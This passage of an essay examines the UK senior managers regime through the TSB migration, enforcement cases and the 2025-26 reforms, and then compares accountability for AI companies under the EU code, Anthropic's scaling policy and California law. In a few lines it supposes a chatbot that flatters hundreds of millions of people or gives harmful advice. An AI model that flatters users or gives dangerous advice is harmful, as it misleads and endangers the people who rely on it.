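| | TSB's migration, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Who proposed | Abarca developed the migration plan, which was part of Sabadell's case for buying TSB |
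| Who advised | Risk staff, internal auditors and outside consultants |
| Who could refuse | The board, which delegated the final approval to one of its committees |
| Who signed | Each head of department, for that department; Abarca also for SABIS |
| What was recorded | Written responsibilities, attestations and a 972-page memo, without the letter from SABIS |
| Who bore consequences | TSB, through fines and redress; Abarca, through a personal fine |

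The PRA punished Abarca for accepting SABIS's assurance without checking it, not for the decision to launch, which was the board's. TSB had assigned him that responsibility in writing two years earlier, so he could not plausibly say that the committees had shared it. Punishing him for this failure was fairer than blaming him for the whole disaster. But because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

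The written responsibilities made it easier to find someone to question, but neither they nor the attestations prevented the failure. If every attestation had the same wording, departments cannot have used them to report anything specific to their own work. An AI company that buys a model or a safety test from a supplier could make Abarca's mistake. To avoid it, the company's approver would need to ask which tests the supplier had finished and show the answer to whoever makes the final decision.

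### Few penalties, and some change in behaviour

Penalties under the regime have been rare. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations in nearly five years and completed one successful case. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

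The best-known cases concern Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FCA later banned him from senior financial jobs because he had approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA that he knew was misleading about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The FCA has also decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of the bank BancTrust, £99,600 for not disclosing that an American regulator had investigated and sanctioned him, according to Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*. That decision is not final because Fuenmayor has taken it to a tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.

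A low number of penalties could mean that managers behave better or that regulators cannot prove their cases. Surveys give some support to the first explanation. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95 per cent of 120 firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that those firms were less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so institutions covered. They were also answering their own regulator, and few firms would want to tell it that its flagship policy did not work.

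The banks' trade association, UK Finance, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found more caution about risk. But it found less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. One would expect this pattern if personal responsibility caused the change, because senior managers have the most to lose. But both surveys measured opinions, and neither compared British banks with similar banks outside the regime or counted how many customers were harmed.

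### Defensive paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

One objection to personal penalties is that they lead people to protect themselves instead of their customers. In interviews for a study published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024), some managers described colleagues who "lawyer up" or avoid risks because they fear personal liability, while others saw more careful decisions and clearer records. Both effects can occur in the same bank, since a manager who expects questions may write down the reasons for a decision and also seek unnecessary legal advice.

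Some of this paperwork is worth having, such as a note of the objections to a decision and the reasons for rejecting them. Paperwork kept mainly to show that the manager has records is not useful, and regulators can discourage it by asking what a manager did with a document. The PRA did this when it criticised Abarca for relying on a letter he had properly obtained.

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses, in which firms complained mostly about routine administration. Large firms said that carrying out thousands of annual assessments of certified staff had turned the certificate into a formality. Others objected to rewriting statements of responsibilities whenever someone covered for a colleague. Several said that the threat of personal accountability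 put off foreign recruits, particularly Americans.

The regulators made the first changes in April 2026. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains that firms now have up to six months to tell them about changes to statements and maps. A firm that makes several changes in that time needs to submit only the latest version. This saves effort, but it could leave the regulators without a record of who was responsible on the day something went wrong. The firm would have to keep the intermediate versions itself, as an AI company would with its behaviour rules.

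A bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by removing the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law and leaving them to the regulators' rules. It would also abolish the statutory system of certification and let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, though those managers would still have the same duties. A minority of respondents warned that firms might let responsibilities become vague, or appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company. The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords by September, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026).

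The changes keep the central idea that a named person answers for each area. They mostly remove work on less senior staff, where the surveys had found the least benefit. The change to statements of responsibilities is riskier, because regulators can relax their own rules more easily than Parliament can repeal a law.

### Concealment and scapegoats

A more serious objection is that people who fear punishment hide mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA have usually escaped a penalty, because the authorities would rather learn about a near miss than punish it. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, Amy Edmondson, who researches teams, found that the better-led wards recorded more medication errors. Nurses there seemed more willing to talk about mistakes, which suggests that a low number of reports can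 be a bad sign.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, firms notified the PRA of only 16 breaches of its conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years. About 7,850 people held approval in that period, so this is roughly one breach for every 490 managers. The low number could mean that senior bankers behaved very well, or that firms may have chosen not to classify some awkward incidents as breaches.

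Defenders of the regime can reply that it also penalises concealment. Senior managers must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, and the FCA relied on this rule, among others, against both Staley and Fuenmayor. Managers are also judged on whether they took reasonable steps, and reporting a fault they discover is one such step. If they were punished for every bad outcome, they would gain nothing by speaking up. This reply is weaker for faults that are unlikely to come out, because a manager who believes nobody will ever find out still has little reason to report them.

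Bank executives also differ from pilots because they can often change the system that produced a mistake, whereas a pilot who reports one usually did not design the cockpit or set the timetable. Protecting executives from all consequences would therefore remove a reason to fix that system. An AI company could reasonably protect a rater or engineer who reports an error and still require an executive to explain why the same error kept happening.

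The third danger is that the named manager becomes a scapegoat. Abarca was the only person the regulators fined for TSB's failure, although the board had approved a launch on the basis of one paragraph about the bank's most important supplier. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left within months of the failure but was not fined. The experiments on voting suggest that outsiders single out whoever is most visible, and publishing a manager's name makes that manager very visible.

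However, the bank's fine was almost 600 times as large as Abarca's, so the regulators did not treat him as the only one at fault. His duties were also written down before the failure, which protects a manager from having to answer for someone else's area. The risk of scapegoating is greater when a company picks the responsible person after a failure, or gives the title to an employee who cannot stop a launch. Regulators guard against that by approving each appointment, provided they ask what the person has the power to refuse.

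### Making a chief executive certify

The law can also tie a person to a company's conduct by making them certify it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports. A chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

It is difficult to prove that the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under this law. Five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

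The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, applied the idea to Facebook (now Meta) in July 2019, when it announced a $5 billion penalty and a new privacy order. Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is running the required privacy programme, and every year that it complies with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg cannot dismiss the compliance officers on his own.

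A British senior manager's statement sets out what that person is responsible for, so a regulator can later ask what they did. The signer of a certificate states that something is true, so certificates work best for claims the signer can check. Zuckerberg can find out whether Meta reviewed the privacy risks of a new product before launch, as the order requires. Nobody could honestly certify that a chatbot will never give a child a harmful reply, but an executive could certify that staff had run a particular test and that the results were below an agreed limit.

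The Facebook order also has a weakness in enforcement. A company can break an order in ways its chief executive did not know about, and then nobody can be held responsible through the certificate. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to comply fully with its privacy obligations and proposed tighter restrictions, but it did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate.

The order would not have covered the Content Risk Standards either. It applies to Meta's chatbots only on questions of privacy, so Zuckerberg could have truthfully certified compliance while the standards allowed romantic conversations with children.

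### Named people at AI companies

The European Union's AI Act includes separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice shows companies how to comply with these rules (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Companies that follow it should allocate responsibility for *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.

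Under the code, the board or one of its committees oversees these risks. Executives who run activities such as research and products own them. An executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the owners, and internal or external auditors check that the arrangements work. This closely resembles the banks' three lines of defence, so the 2013 commission's warning applies here too. If the monitoring executive lacks the standing to challenge the head of research, the company will have four layers of responsibility without an effective check.

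The code is less demanding than the British regime. A company has to tell the EU's AI Office how it has allocated responsibilities, but no regulator approves the executives in advance, and the public may never learn their names. Penalties under the Act fall on the company. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

Whether the code covers ordinary behaviour rules depends on the scale of the harm. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. A chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people might qualify as a risk to public health, though a company could argue otherwise. A rule about fasting plans would probably fall outside the code.

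The AI Act also divides duties among the company that provides a model, the one that builds a product on it and the one that uses the product. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division works badly for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because responsibility is fragmented among companies. The code addresses a different problem, how to allocate responsibility within the company that provides the model. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot built on an AI company's model would need its own manager to answer for the chatbot, and that manager would need enough information from the AI company to do the job.

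At Anthropic, it is easier to identify who is responsible for catastrophic risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Under that month's version of the policy, Kaplan and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its capabilities. The officer also received reports of the company not following the policy, and had to tell the board about serious ones.

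That comes close to having a decision owner, although two people share the decision and the company wrote the rule for itself. But the policy does not make the officer responsible for approving the constitution or for how Claude talks to a lonely teenager, so a company can make someone responsible for the rarest harms without naming anyone for everyday ones.

California's laws have a similar gap. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not require a company to make a named executive answerable for the plan. Another law that took effect the same day covers everyday conversations with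 companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but does not require them to name a manager responsible for it.

In July 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an amendment to the British financial services bill. It would require financial firms that develop or use AI to have an officer responsible for it, according to Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). This would cover ordinary uses, such as a bank's customer service chatbot. Holmes said the officer would be a "point person" who coordinated the firm's use of AI, and that the board and senior managers would keep their existing responsibilities. The officer might therefore have no power to stop the chatbot, even if they knew more about it than anyone else. In small firms, the officer could be a function instead of a person.

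| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Does it cover ordinary behaviour rules? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order on Facebook, 2019 | Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers certify compliance | Only where they affect privacy |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Executives to whom the company allocates systemic risks | Only if the harm could be systemic |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, October 2024 | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | No, only catastrophic risks |
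| California's frontier AI law, 2026 | The company | No, only catastrophic risks |
| California's companion chatbot law, 2026 | The company | Yes, some of them, including those on suicide |
| Lord Holmes's amendment, 2026 | An AI officer in each financial firm | Yes, but only in financial firms |

The British regime already covers some AI behaviour indirectly. A bank must have a senior manager responsible for its loan business, and if its chatbot misleads customers about loans, the regulators can ask what that manager did to test it. The regime does not apply if the AI model behind that chatbot gives dangerous advice about sleeping pills through the AI company's own app. The user's family would have to learn from court documents or a leak whether anyone at the company was responsible for preventing it.
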